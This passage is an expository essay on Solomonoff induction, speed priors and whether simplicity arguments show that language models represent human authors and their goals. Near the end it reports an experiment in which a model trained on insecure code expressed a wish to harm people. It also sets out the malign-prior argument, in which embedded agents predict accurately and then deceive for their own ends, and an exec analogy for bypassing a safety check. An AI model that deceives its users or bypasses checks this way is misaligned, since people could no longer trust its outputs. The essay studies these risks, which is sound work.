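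Adding the alternating program to the predictor's hypotheses fixes this one failure, but the improved predictor is also computable, so the same recipe produces a new sequence on which it fails. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, add that the rival that makes the opposite predictions needs only about as much computing time as the predictor.

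The Solomonoff mixture escapes because nobody can run step 2 on it. This saves the first of Putnam's conditions by giving up the second.

### Neth's dilemma

The Solomonoff prior depends on the choice of description language, and it is uncomputable. Its defenders' standard reply to the first problem is that all Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate, and their standard reply to the second is that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that these two replies do not work together.

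The convergence answer relies on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Suppose two probability distributions agree about which events have probability zero. Then, with probability one, the largest disagreement between them about any event shrinks to nothing as they learn from the same data. By the invariance theorem, each Solomonoff prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other does, so they meet this condition. ("With probability one" leaves room for exceptions, and Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these priors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.)

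One can approximate the prior by stopping the search for programs after a fixed time and using the programs found by then. This approximation is computable, so Putnam's recipe produces a computable sequence to which it gives probability zero. A second approximation that uses another language or cuts off the search differently may give probability zero to a different computable sequence. Each approximation may then give positive probability to something the other rules out. In that case, the two don't meet the condition of the theorem and aren't guaranteed to converge.

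Neth illustrates the mismatch with two very simple distributions. One treats every bit as a fair coin toss, so it gives probability zero to the endless string of zeros. The other gives that string probability one. Neth also cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that when the condition fails, at least one of the two distributions must give positive probability to complete polarization, in which the same evidence drives the two towards the greatest possible disagreement.

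Convergence guarantees that the choice of language stops mattering, but it requires the uncomputable priors, which nobody can use. Approximations lose this guarantee. To keep it, one could accept only approximations that agree about what has probability zero, but then all of them would exclude some computable pattern in advance, and the Solomonoff prior was meant to exclude none.

Neth doubts that a defender can treat the approximations as only calculating tools and say that the reasoner's real prior is still the uncomputable one. Any physical agent presumably acts according to something computable, so it is unclear what would make the uncomputable prior the agent's own.

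Even with a single approximation, more computing can make a prediction worse for a while. A prediction is the ratio of two values of M, and that ratio may move up and down as the estimates of both rise. Sterkenburg asks when the user should stop and read off the answer. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies to it. Without such a rule, it is hard to see how anyone could follow the procedure.

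Neth's argument removes the guarantee that two approximations will agree, but it does not show that sensible ones will disagree in practice. We can test two actual predictors on the same text, but agreement there does not show whether they would agree on other text, so anyone who prefers a "natural" language still has to justify that preference.

### Whether the theory justifies Occam's razor

Sterkenburg argues against using the theory to support Occam's razor, partly because the regret bound needs only positive weights. He also questions whether the preference for short programs means anything by itself. Any probability distribution corresponds to a code that gives shorter codewords to more probable strings, so every predictor favours simplicity by some measure of length, even one that predicts that all emeralds will turn out to be grue.

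He makes a similar argument about approximation. Some researchers treat the Solomonoff prior as a gold standard that practical methods should approach. But for any computable method, one can choose a universal machine and a time limit under which the method already counts as an approximation. The advice to approximate the ideal then says little more than "include as many hypotheses as you can". To say which approximations are better, one has to argue for a particular language, and Sterkenburg thinks such an argument is really an argument for particular assumptions about the data. (He has the same doubt about attempts to explain the success of deep learning this way.)

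Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter defended the gold-standard view in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). According to Neth, they discussed the convergence answer and explored, but did not settle, whether some universal machines are more natural than others. Neither defence fully answers the objections.

Ebtekar and colleagues have a better reply. They accept that simplicity is relative to a language and ask what a reasoner could do instead. In one of their examples, an unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19. Three observations show that it takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The functions x and x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) both fit, but the first takes 0 to 0 and the second takes 0 to 9. Altogether 19^16 functions fit, with an equal number giving each of the 19 possible values at 0.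 Experience with earlier problems cannot break the tie, because inferring what the next problem will be like is another problem of the same kind. So every learner starts with some preference that it did not get from data.

One proposal is to prefer accessible programs, meaning those that can be obtained with a short instruction. Accessibility depends on the information one already has, called an information vantage point. Someone who owns a copy of "Hamlet" needs only the title to obtain the whole play, while someone without access to a copy would need the full text. Formally, the universal machine gets an extra tape that holds all the existing information, and Solomonoff induction proceeds as before with programs that can read the tape. The tape also includes any more convenient programming language the reasoner has.

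Their main theorem shows that, up to a constant, this mixture's extra log loss relative to any rival is at most the information about the data that the rival's code contains and the tape lacks. A companion result shows that a short program cannot be expected to create such information, even with random bits. A rival that does much better must have had some of this information in advance, such as a copy of the test questions.

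This answers much of what Sterkenburg asks for. It gives a reason to use the family of languages that have access to everything the reasoner knows, and unlike the convergence answer, it applies to a finite amount of data. But Ebtekar and colleagues say they cannot be sure the mixture will predict accurately, only that no realistic alternative will do substantially better. The theorem also concerns only log loss, so it does not favour either of two hypotheses that predict the same text equally well.

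The reply also requires us to specify whose background knowledge counts when we measure simplicity. "Person who wants X" is a short instruction for an engineer because her tape contains novels, biographies and psychology textbooks, but an untrained network has nothing of the kind. (A pretrained network differs from both, since its weights can themselves serve as a description language.) An argument that a trained model will contain people because people are simple has to measure simplicity relative to the network, and it is easy to measure it relative to oneself by mistake.

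### Charging for running time

None of these languages penalizes a program for running longer. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that, with infinite computation to search for good predictors, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. An actual learner has to find and run its programs with limited computation.

Levin proposed a measure that includes time. For a string x, it is

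Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p + log2 of the number of steps p takes), over all programs p that print x

Each doubling of the running time adds as much to the total as one extra bit of program. A 100-bit program that runs for 1,024 (2^10) steps has a total of 110.

Taking the logarithm of the running time makes Kt a measure of how long it takes to find a program that prints x by search. Suppose the search runs all programs side by side and gives each program of n bits a share 2^(-n) of the computing time. A program of n bits that needs t steps then finishes once the whole search has taken about 2^n × t steps. The base-2 logarithm of this number is n + log2 t, which is the quantity Kt uses to score the program.

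The charge also makes the measure computable. If only length counts, a searcher can never be sure of having found the shortest program that prints x, because a shorter one may still be running and might yet print it. The charge makes a program's total rise as it runs, so once some program has printed x with a total of 110, the searcher can rule out any program whose total has passed 110.

Jürgen Schmidhuber turned the idea into a prior over data in *The Speed Prior* (2002). His version works in phases. Phase i has probability 2^(-i) and lets a program of n bits run for 2^(i − n) steps, so a program that needs t steps can finish only in phase n + log2 t or later. Multiplying the probability of reaching such a phase by the program's usual weight of 2^(-n) gives about 2^(-2n) ÷ t, which counts the program's length twice and the logarithm of its running time once.

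Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter studied a variant in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016). In their version a program has the weight 2^(-n) ÷ t, so its cost in bits is the same sum of length and log time as in Kt. A regret bound follows just as it did for the Solomonoff prior. For any program p that prints the data,

log loss on N bits ≤ length of p + log2 of the steps p takes to print N bits

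If a program of 1,000 bits takes N² steps to print N bits, the bound for a million bits is about 1,040, compared with 1,000 without the charge for running time. The charge adds little here, though it keeps growing slowly with the length of the data.

Filan and colleagues proved a result of this type for their own prior, covering sources that involve chance. If a program can estimate the source's probabilities in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of N, then the expected extra log loss grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of N. For Schmidhuber's original prior, they proved good prediction only on sequences without randomness and left the case with chance open. They also showed that neither prior can be computed in polynomial time, and theirs takes doubly exponential time in general, so neither is practical.

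If a program takes 2^N steps to print N bits, the charge for running time alone is N bits, so the bound guarantees nothing better than tossing a coin for every bit. Some sequence of this kind must exist, because a speed prior is computable and Putnam's recipe therefore defeats it. Writing the defeating sequence is very slow because it requires computing the speed prior at every step.

### A short slow program against a long fast one

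Suppose two programs print exactly the data seen so far. Program A is 500 bits long and takes 2^300 steps. Program B is 700 bits long and takes 2^40 steps, about a trillion. An ordinary computer could finish B in under an hour, but no computer could finish A, since 2^300 is far greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

| Measure | Total for A | Total for B | Favoured program |
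|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 500 | 700 | A, by 2^200 |
| Length plus log time, as in Kt | 800 | 740 | B, by 2^60 |
| Twice the length plus log time, as in Schmidhuber's prior | 1,300 | 1,440 | A, by 2^140 |

Both speed priors penalize slow programs, but they rank A and B differently because they weigh running time against length differently. B is 200 bits longer than A, while A takes 2^260 times as long to run. B therefore ranks higher if each doubling of running time adds a penalty equivalent to more than 200/260, or about 0.77, bits of length. The penalty is one bit under Kt, which favors B, and half a bit under Schmidhuber's prior, which favors A.

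Physics suggests that speed is not a reason to accept B. Writing out the quantum state of 300 particles with two levels each takes 2^300 numbers, although the equations that govern the particles may fit on a page. Program A could be a direct simulation of those equations, and B a false theory that happens to match every experiment so far. Before a new experiment that could tell them apart, the Kt charge would give odds of 2^60 to 1 in favor of the false theory. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's joke that nature is not, to his knowledge, hampered by the computability restrictions that statisticians face. The same point applies to limits on running time. Physicists believe slow theories and calculate with fast approximations to them, which works only if they keep what they believe separate from what they calculate with.

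The objection is much weaker against claims about what a trained network contains. A network can perform only a limited number of operations per prediction, so it can't run program A even if A is the true theory. A fixed limit on running time may therefore be a more realistic model of a network than a charge that grows with running time. A limit of 2^50 steps allows B and rules out A, whatever the exchange rate.

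The Kt charge is small for any program that could actually run. A machine that carries out 10^18 steps a second for thirty years completes about 2^90 steps, so the charge for any program it could finish is at most 90 bits. Suppose a program that models people needs a trillion steps per page. Over a million pages, its charge is about 60 bits. If it saves even one bit per page compared with a faster program, the total saving is a million bits, far more than the charge.

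### Questions to ask of a simplicity argument

Someone who has to judge a claim that one explanation is simpler than another can ask for three things.

1. **The language.** In what language did the author count the bits, and does it have a built-in word for the idea in dispute? Count the length of the translators to and from another reasonable language. If the lead of one explanation, in total bits, is greater than the two translators together, changing between those languages cannot reverse it.
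2. **The charge for time.** Does the claim concern what is true of the world or what a network can compute? A charge for running time is hard to justify for the first and hard to avoid for the second. The author should also give the exchange rate, since the choice between A and B depends on it.
3. **The result after changing both.** Repeat the comparison with another language and another charge. In the invented example, the agentic program wins in both languages once there are more than 20,200 pages. If two explanations give the same probabilities to every page, more text will not help, and the author has to defend the language and the charge themselves.

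## Comparing agentic and non-agentic explanations of human text

Step 2 of the argument from simplicity is the claim that programs that model people predict human text in fewer total bits than programs that don't. Each program's total is its length plus its log loss, which is the length of a two-part code. To transmit a collection of messages exactly with this code, a sender first sends the program, then uses its predictions to encode the messages, using fewer bits for likelier ones.

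### What better prediction has to make up for

Suppose there are two explanations of a collection of short messages, with figures invented for illustration. One uses surface statistics, such as which words tend to follow which. It takes 1,000 bits to state and has a log loss of 50 bits per message. The other describes authors with goals and how they choose words to pursue them. It takes 10,000 bits to state and has a log loss of 45 bits per message.

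| Messages | Surface statistics | Authors with goals | Shorter total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Statistics, by 9,000 bits |
| 1,000 | 51,000 | 55,000 | Statistics, by 4,000 bits |
| 1,800 | 91,000 | 91,000 | Neither |
| 2,000 | 101,000 | 100,000 | Authors, by 1,000 bits |

The explanation that includes authors with goals takes 9,000 more bits to state than the non-agentic one but saves 5 bits per message, so the two have equal total length after 1,800 messages. After 2,000 messages, the odds in favour of authors with goals are 2^1,000 to 1.

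The simplicity prior alone therefore favors the non-agentic explanation by a factor of 2^9,000. The agentic explanation can overcome this only by predicting the text better. If its account of goals saved one bit per message instead of five, it would need 9,000 messages to make up the difference, and if it saved nothing, it could never do so.

Language models train on far more than 9,000 messages, so the number of bits needed to state the explanation may matter less than which alternatives it is compared with. A third explanation could track the topic and mood of a message but contain no goals. Suppose it takes 5,000 bits to state and has a log loss of 46 bits per message. After 2,000 messages its total is 97,000 bits, 3,000 fewer than the explanation with goals, and its total remains lower until 5,000 messages. Someone who compared only the first two explanations at 2,000 messages would wrongly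 conclude that goals best explain the text.

All these figures also depend on the description language. In *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, Pruss (2026) proposes a language that suits humans as communicators, in which goals would presumably have short descriptions. *Human priors, features and models, languages, and Solmonoff induction*, however, warns that people's built-in social concepts are unreliable outside social life.

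### The intentional stance as compression

Taking the intentional stance towards something means predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The term comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) compares the patterns found this way with a printed picture to explain what makes them real.

The picture has 900 dots. A program prints ten black dots, then ten white dots, and so on, which produces a row of black bars. Random noise then flips some of the dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule and a list of exceptions usually takes fewer. If the rule takes 100 bits (an invented figure) and each exception takes 10, enough to pick out one dot in 900, then a picture with nine wrong dots takes 190 bits. With 80 wrong dots the total reaches 900, and listing the exceptions this way no longer saves any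 bits. One of Dennett's pictures is so noisy that describing it with the rule tends to take slightly more bits than sending it dot by dot.

Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit copy, whether or not anyone has found that description. He thinks beliefs and desires pass this test because we use them to predict one another so well. Any single prediction may shorten the description only a little. In chess, he says, the intentional stance can usually rule out only ninety percent of the legal moves. If all legal moves were equally likely, that would shorten the description by about 3.3 bits per move, or about 130 bits over forty moves.

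Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* describes Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict the Dow Jones closing average days in advance by following subatomic particles. Dennett holds they would still miss something if they did not also see us as having beliefs and desires. In a two-part code, the Martians' log loss is zero, but their explanation has to include the state of an enormous number of particles. A few sentences about brokers who want to sell would be far shorter and would predict a sale whether the broker telephones or writes.

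Philosophers disagree about what such a success shows. Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views. On one, asking whether a person has a certain belief is like asking whether she has a virus, an objective fact about her insides. On the other, it is like asking whether she has style or talent. Dennett takes a position between them, that the pattern in her behaviour is objectively there but needn't match any separate structure in her brain.

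If describing human text in terms of its authors makes the description shorter, a language model can learn to exploit that pattern during training. But it might do so without having any part that corresponds to an author's belief, so determining what the model represents requires evidence from the network itself.

### Computing the probability of an agent

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's idea into a calculation. In the paper, a device is something an observer describes directly by how it responds to inputs, and an agent is something the observer describes by the goal it pursues. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case. The neural network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, because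 "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a list of its weights.

Let x be the inputs that the system has received and y its outputs. The calculation uses two mixtures:

M_device(y | x) = the sum, over all devices d, of w_d × P_d(y | x)

M_agent(y | x) = the sum, over all goals u, of w_u × P_u(y | x)

Here w_d and w_u are prior weights. P_d(y | x) is the probability of the outputs if the system follows the response rule d. P_u(y | x) is their probability if it pursues goal u, usually taking one of the best actions for u but sometimes making a mistake. The calculation averages over all possible rates of mistakes. If agents and devices start with a probability of 1/2 each, then

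P(agent | x, y) = M_agent(y | x) ÷ (M_agent(y | x) + M_device(y | x))

This compares two whole families of explanations, so it doesn't require anyone to find the single best agent or device.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which are its possible goals. A device's next move depends on the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move, which gives 24 situations. The device mixture must learn what the triangle does in each one. On the first visit to a situation, all four moves have probability 1/4 and the loss is 2 bits. If the triangle makes the same move on the next two visits, the loss falls to 1.3 bits and then to 1.

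The agent mixture instead works out the best routes to each balloon from a map. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent mixture had a log loss of 16.3 bits and the device mixture 26.2. The difference of 9.9 bits gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. These are some of the other results, converted to bits:

| Path of the triangle | Device loss | Agent loss | Better explanation |
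|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | Device |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 120.5 | 103.9 | Agent |
| Along the walls | 29.0 | 65.7 | Device |
| Random moves, for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 | Device, slightly |

The route to the blue balloon was nearly twice as long as necessary, but the agentic explanation still did better than the non-agentic one, because it is hard for something that only reacts to the next cell to reach that balloon at all.

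On another path, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then changed course for a second. The device mixture had a loss of 93.0 bits. Agents that had to keep one goal throughout had a loss of 132.9 bits, so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues let the agents change goals occasionally, their loss fell to 43.7 bits and the triangle looked like an agent. A low probability of agency may therefore only mean that the observer considered the wrong kind of agent. This matters for text because writers change their minds and pursue several goals at once.

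The result also depends on how capable the devices are. The grid devices could only react to what was in front of them, just as the surface statistics in the invented example could only count words. Suppose the observer instead allows every computable device, weighted by program length. An agent is also a program, so the device mixture contains a copy of every agent, lengthened by an interpreter that turns goals into actions. If this interpreter takes 5,000 bits, the agent mixture can never lead by more than 5,000 bits. Once the lead reached that limit, the device mixture would predict just as well, using a "device" program that contains a goal and a planner.

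Penalizing the devices for running time weakens this limit, but the agent mixture's planning carries no such penalty, so nearly everything may then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting the length of each goal twice to compensate, though it's hard to see why twice would be the right amount.

For any deterministic device, one can write down a goal that rewards each move the device would make. An agent with this goal behaves exactly like the device. If every computable goal and every device is allowed, "agent" and "device" may therefore only be labels for two ways of writing the same program.

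### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

The goal "do exactly what this thing does" is also the basis of a result about people in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an observer can infer what someone wants from their actions. The usual methods assume that people act rationally, apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the observer has to infer both the person's goals and how they pursue them.

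Armstrong and Mindermann represent the goals by a reward function R, which gives a score to each action in each situation. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, a rule that fixes what the person does in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with someone's policy π if

p(R) = π

They assume that the observer already knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so more observation can't help.

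Many pairs are compatible with any policy. Take the story in which David writes Linda a lukewarm reference. If the rest of his behaviour fits too, all of these pairs produce the same letter:

| What David wants | How he chooses | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| The job | He takes sensible steps towards what he wants | (p, R) |
| Nothing | He follows his policy whatever the reward is | (indifferent planner, zero reward) |
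| To do exactly what his policy prescribes | He takes the action with the highest immediate reward | (greedy planner, reward for following π) |
| To avoid doing what his policy prescribes | He takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | (anti-greedy planner, penalty for following π) |
| Not to get the job | He takes steps that would be sensible if he wanted the opposite | (−p, −R) |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three pairs in the middle degenerate. Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, since an indifferent planner can ignore it. An assistant that tried to serve David without knowing which pair was right could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever the assistant does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

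One would hope that a simplicity prior rules out such contrived pairs, but it doesn't. The argument goes as follows.

1. Take the shortest program for any compatible pair (p, R), and suppose that it has 10,000 bits.
2. Add an instruction to apply p to R. The program now produces the policy π.
3. Add an instruction to turn π into a planner that ignores its input, and attach a reward of zero.

If the added instructions take 50 bits, the indifferent pair has a program of at most 10,050 bits. No compatible pair can be more than 50 bits shorter than this one, because we could have started from any of them. Similar constructions give the other two degenerate pairs. (In a contrived language the added instructions could be very long, so the result is limited to languages that express these basic operations briefly.)

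This is compatible with goals often compressing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a reward function is usually much more succinct than a policy. The shortest program for David's policy may well compute how to get him the job. But the indifferent pair can include that whole program and label it "planner", so it keeps the compression while describing David as wanting nothing.

The pair (−p, −R) is a separate difficulty. It reverses every goal and then has the planner reverse them back, which takes two minus signs. If these add ten bits to the description, a simplicity prior would favour the original pair by about 1,000 to 1. But the sign is partly a convention, and in a language whose planners minimize rather than maximize, the pair with the reversed sign could be shorter.

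Penalizing running time does not remove the degenerate pairs either. The indifferent planner takes about as long to run as the policy. The greedy planner would be slower if it had to check whether each possible action matches the policy, but if it can read the reward function's code, it can find the policy there and run it once. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the degenerate pairs in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one could use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the others, which would spread the complexity between the planner and the reward.

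### Whether the true goals could still be the simplest

The argument shows that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair, but not that they are simpler than the true one. A simplicity prior could therefore still recover David's real goals if the true pair happened to be the shortest. If the true pair were 50 bits shorter than any degenerate pair, for example, the prior would favor it over each of them by at least 2^50 to 1.

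Armstrong and Mindermann think this is unlikely, but they call the claim a conjecture and argue for it informally. A pair that matches human judgement has to specify exactly how irrational people are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner must include the size of each such bias. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian participants in a 1984 study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in another study some people changed their minds about which choices were rational after hearing an argument. The right pair would therefore contain information about whose judgement it follows, in addition to the information in the policy. Finally, philosophers and economists have long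 looked for a simple way to derive people's goals from their behaviour and haven't found one.

These arguments are weaker than the proof. They show that the true pair is complicated, but they would need to show that it is longer than the shortest program for David's policy, which is complicated too. If David's brain works by combining goals with a planning process, the shortest program might do the same. The true pair would then be the shortest pair, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they contain it.

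One can also object that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and this split also has degenerate versions, such as an empty void as the initial conditions and a "law" that lists everything that will ever happen. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

The comparison with physics is only partly convincing. A physicist mainly wants to predict events, including the results of experiments nobody has run, and two theories that agree on all of them are equally good for that purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows everything David would do, but still has to work out which of his actions were mistakes. A wrong answer matters as soon as someone tries to help him. The shortest program for a human being is also unlikely to divide neatly into one part for goals and one for planning. Simplicity might recover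 people's real goals, but it isn't guaranteed to.

People often write down what they want, but this is evidence of their goals only if we assume that people usually report them honestly. Someone who writes "I should be exercising, but I'm watching television" appears to tell us which action is the mistake. But writing is also behaviour, and every compatible planner-reward pair, including the one with the indifferent planner, produces the same sentence. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like honest reporting normative, and infer that people must share many of them, since we often agree about what others want. A follow-up, *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues that such assumptions can single out a reasonable reward function.

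We could also look at how someone reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only with one unlikely hand, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice matches his bet. Perhaps she wants his money and has calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his manner that he holds the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If we could read the procedure in Alice's head and knew what its symbols stood for, we could see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, and whether she was trying to win.

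This doesn't make text harder to predict, and a program that models people can still predict it better than surface statistics can, even if its labels for their goals are wrong. But this does limit what we can infer from step 2. Even if a network predicts David's letters very well, we can't conclude that it represents him as wanting the job. We would need evidence about its internal workings, as we do with Alice.

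### What experiments found inside language models

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas claims that language models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author, and of people mentioned in the text. He also claims that these representations affect what the model writes next, much as a person's intentions affect what they say.

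Andreas tested both claims in a toy world. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, even where the two contradict each other. Each article in an encyclopedia contains ten statements that its author believes. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles without author labels.

The network's own articles mostly kept to one point of view: 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and the remaining 36% only with an O author. Andreas then fitted a linear formula to predict the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token (a unit of text) of each article. It was 98% accurate on new articles. When he set the network's initial state to the average for A articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time.

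The 98% is about the best possible result if the two sets are equally large and have no statements in common, and the formula is given five statements. The only unavoidable error is then to mistake an O author for an A or B author when all five statements happen to come from one set. This happens to 1 in 16 O authors, who make up a third of all authors, so a perfect reasoner would be right about 98% of the time.

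On the same assumptions, once a predictor has identified an author as type A or B, only half of the statements remain possible, which saves one bit per statement. After subtracting the bits it takes to infer the type, the average saving is about 5 bits per article, or roughly 50,000 bits over the whole encyclopedia. If there are 1,000 statements in all, specifying which set each belongs to takes about 1,000 bits, so a model of the author types starts to give a shorter total encoding after about 200 articles.

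In the toy world, however, authors only list statements, so "there are three types of author" and "there are three types of article" describe the same program. The results show that a network can infer and use a hidden source, but that source need not be anything like a mind.

Andreas also reviewed experiments on more natural text. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. The activity of a single unit in the network predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Fixing the unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews, so the unit affected the sentiment of the text as well as correlating with it. The unit may represent what the reviewer intended to convey, or only the tone of the review, as in the third explanation of the invented example.

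In 2021, Belinda Li and colleagues studied language models processing text adventures and descriptions of laboratory procedures. They could read the state of objects from a model's internal activity with up to 97% accuracy, even when the text only implied that state. After they edited a model's representation of a beaker to mark the beaker as empty, the model never gave instructions to pour it out. Andreas treats this as a representation of the author's beliefs. But in these texts, the author's beliefs about the beaker are usually true, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model represents those beliefs or the laboratory itself.

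Separating agentic from non-agentic explanations requires a case in which a person holds a false belief. Andreas gives an example in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, a version of GPT-3 wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt described Pat as never having seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and added that this was incorrect. The model therefore distinguished Pat's belief from the fact, but two samples are too few to measure how reliably it does so.

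Andreas's example for desires is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people on the internet often answer wrongly. With a standard prompt, a model answered about 38% of them truthfully. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" who wanted to be truthful, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The prompts included no information about the test questions. The model had apparently learned to distinguish some true answers from popular ones, and used the description of the speaker to choose between them. Again, though, the explanations "careful academic text" and "a person who wants to tell the truth" predict much the same answers.

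These models are old and much weaker than current ones. Andreas also stressed that the experiments showed only narrow aspects of belief and desire, all in English. His paper opens with a self-contradictory sample in which the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before her mother died, but also ate it as a child because her mother always made it.

Marks and colleagues collect more recent evidence about what models learn from text beyond its literal content. In one study, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states. The bird names don't imply this number, but a writer who used them would probably have lived in the nineteenth century and believed it was correct.

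Another group of studies varied the apparent intention behind a text. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. In unrelated conversations, the model then expressed a wish to harm people. Other researchers trained models on the same code but with requests that explicitly asked for it to be insecure, and these models did not show the broad change in behaviour. The code was the same in both cases, so its word statistics can't explain the difference. Marks and colleagues explain it by what the examples imply about the writer. Someone who secretly adds security holes is probably malicious, whereas someone who adds them on request is just following instructions.

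That explanation fits well, but it relies on inferring a representation from behaviour. Researchers have also looked for such representations directly, using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into separate features. Marks and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Adly Templeton and colleagues that found features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm. These features were strongly active on text in which people showed those traits, and when the researchers activated them artificially, the Assistant character showed the traits too. This is stronger evidence that networks represent something about people than the review experiment provides, because secrecy involves what a person is trying to hide, not just tone.

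These experiments did not measure how many bits the representations save, the subject of step 2. A direct test would remove a representation of what an author believes or wants and record how much the log loss rises on ordinary text. A matching test would remove representations of topic and tone instead. If the loss rose by five bits per message in the first test, after allowing for any damage to other abilities, the saving would match the one in the invented example. If it hardly rose, the network would be predicting most human text with little use of its models of authors.

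## Checking the simplest programs for agents of their own

A program that predicts David's letter by modelling David contains an agent because a person wrote the letter. Other programs in the Solomonoff prior could contain agents who have no connection with the text and predict it for their own purposes. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that such agents may control a large part of the prior and could use it to mislead anyone who relies on its predictions. Mark Xu set out this malign prior argument at greater length, with examples, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). "Malign" refers to the agents' intentions. They would predict accurately until a prediction affected something they cared about, and then predict whatever served their goals.

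### Four programs that predict a typist

Suppose that someone wants to predict what a certain person will type next. Xu lists four programs that could do it:

1. Simulate the person and the immediate surroundings.
2. Simulate the whole Earth and read off what this person types.
3. Simulate the universe from its beginning and read off what this person types.
4. Simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and read off what the person types in their simulation.

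Each program needs a description of what to simulate and a pointer, which specifies where and when to read the output. The prior counts only length, so it doesn't matter that the third program simulates billions of years. The universe probably had a much simpler beginning than the Earth's present state, which makes the third program's description shorter than those of the first two. Its pointer is longer because it has to pick one keyboard out of a whole universe. Xu thinks the third program's total length may still be the shortest of the three. The fourth could be even shorter if the other universe has simpler laws than ours and its inhabitants find the typist themselves.

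Xu illustrates how such a detour could be the shortest route with an invented programming language, python^10. It is Python, except that the programmer has to type every letter and digit ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. A program that prints "Hello, world!" then takes 67 characters. But Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program. One can type exec with each letter repeated, put the normal Python program after it in quotation marks, and get the same result in 66 characters. In a longer program, 1,000 letters and digits outside quotation marks would take 10,000 characters if typed directly, but only a little over 1,000 with exec. Nearly every shortest program in python^10 is therefore a Python program with exec in front. If the designer of python^10 had added a safety check that Python lacks, all of these programs would bypass it. In the Solomonoff prior, a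 simple universe with capable inhabitants could play the same role as exec.

Xu argues that a program that predicts a typist correctly and then lies need not be longer than one that only predicts, because nobody has to write the lie into the program. The fourth program specifies the laws of a universe, its starting state and a pointer. The universe's inhabitants evolve, work out that someone elsewhere may be using the Solomonoff prior, and decide for themselves when to be accurate and when to lie. The program would be exactly as long if they had decided to be honest. By contrast, "alternate, then ones" was longer than "alternate for ever" because it had to include the switch.

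But if the inhabitants of only one such universe in 1,000 would choose to do this, the treacherous programs have 1/1,000 of the weight of all programs of that kind. Adding about ten bits to a program's length would reduce its weight by the same factor.

### Xu's guesses about the size of the effect

To estimate how simple a universe with agents could be, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a few fixed rules. The shortest known programs for it take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. Xu uses the lowest figure because the agents can concentrate on people whose language has a short program for the agents' universe. He guesses that a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life would fit in a square of eight by eight cells, adding 8 bytes, and that a rule such as "read this cell at such-and-such intervals" would add 2 more.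 His total is about 16 bytes, and he considers anything from 10 to 1,000 reasonable.

The figure for the starting pattern has the weakest support. Xu's reference points are a ten-cell pattern that grows without limit and a twelve-cell pattern that copies itself in a variant of the game. Neither is close to intelligent life, and nobody knows whether any 64-cell pattern leads to it.

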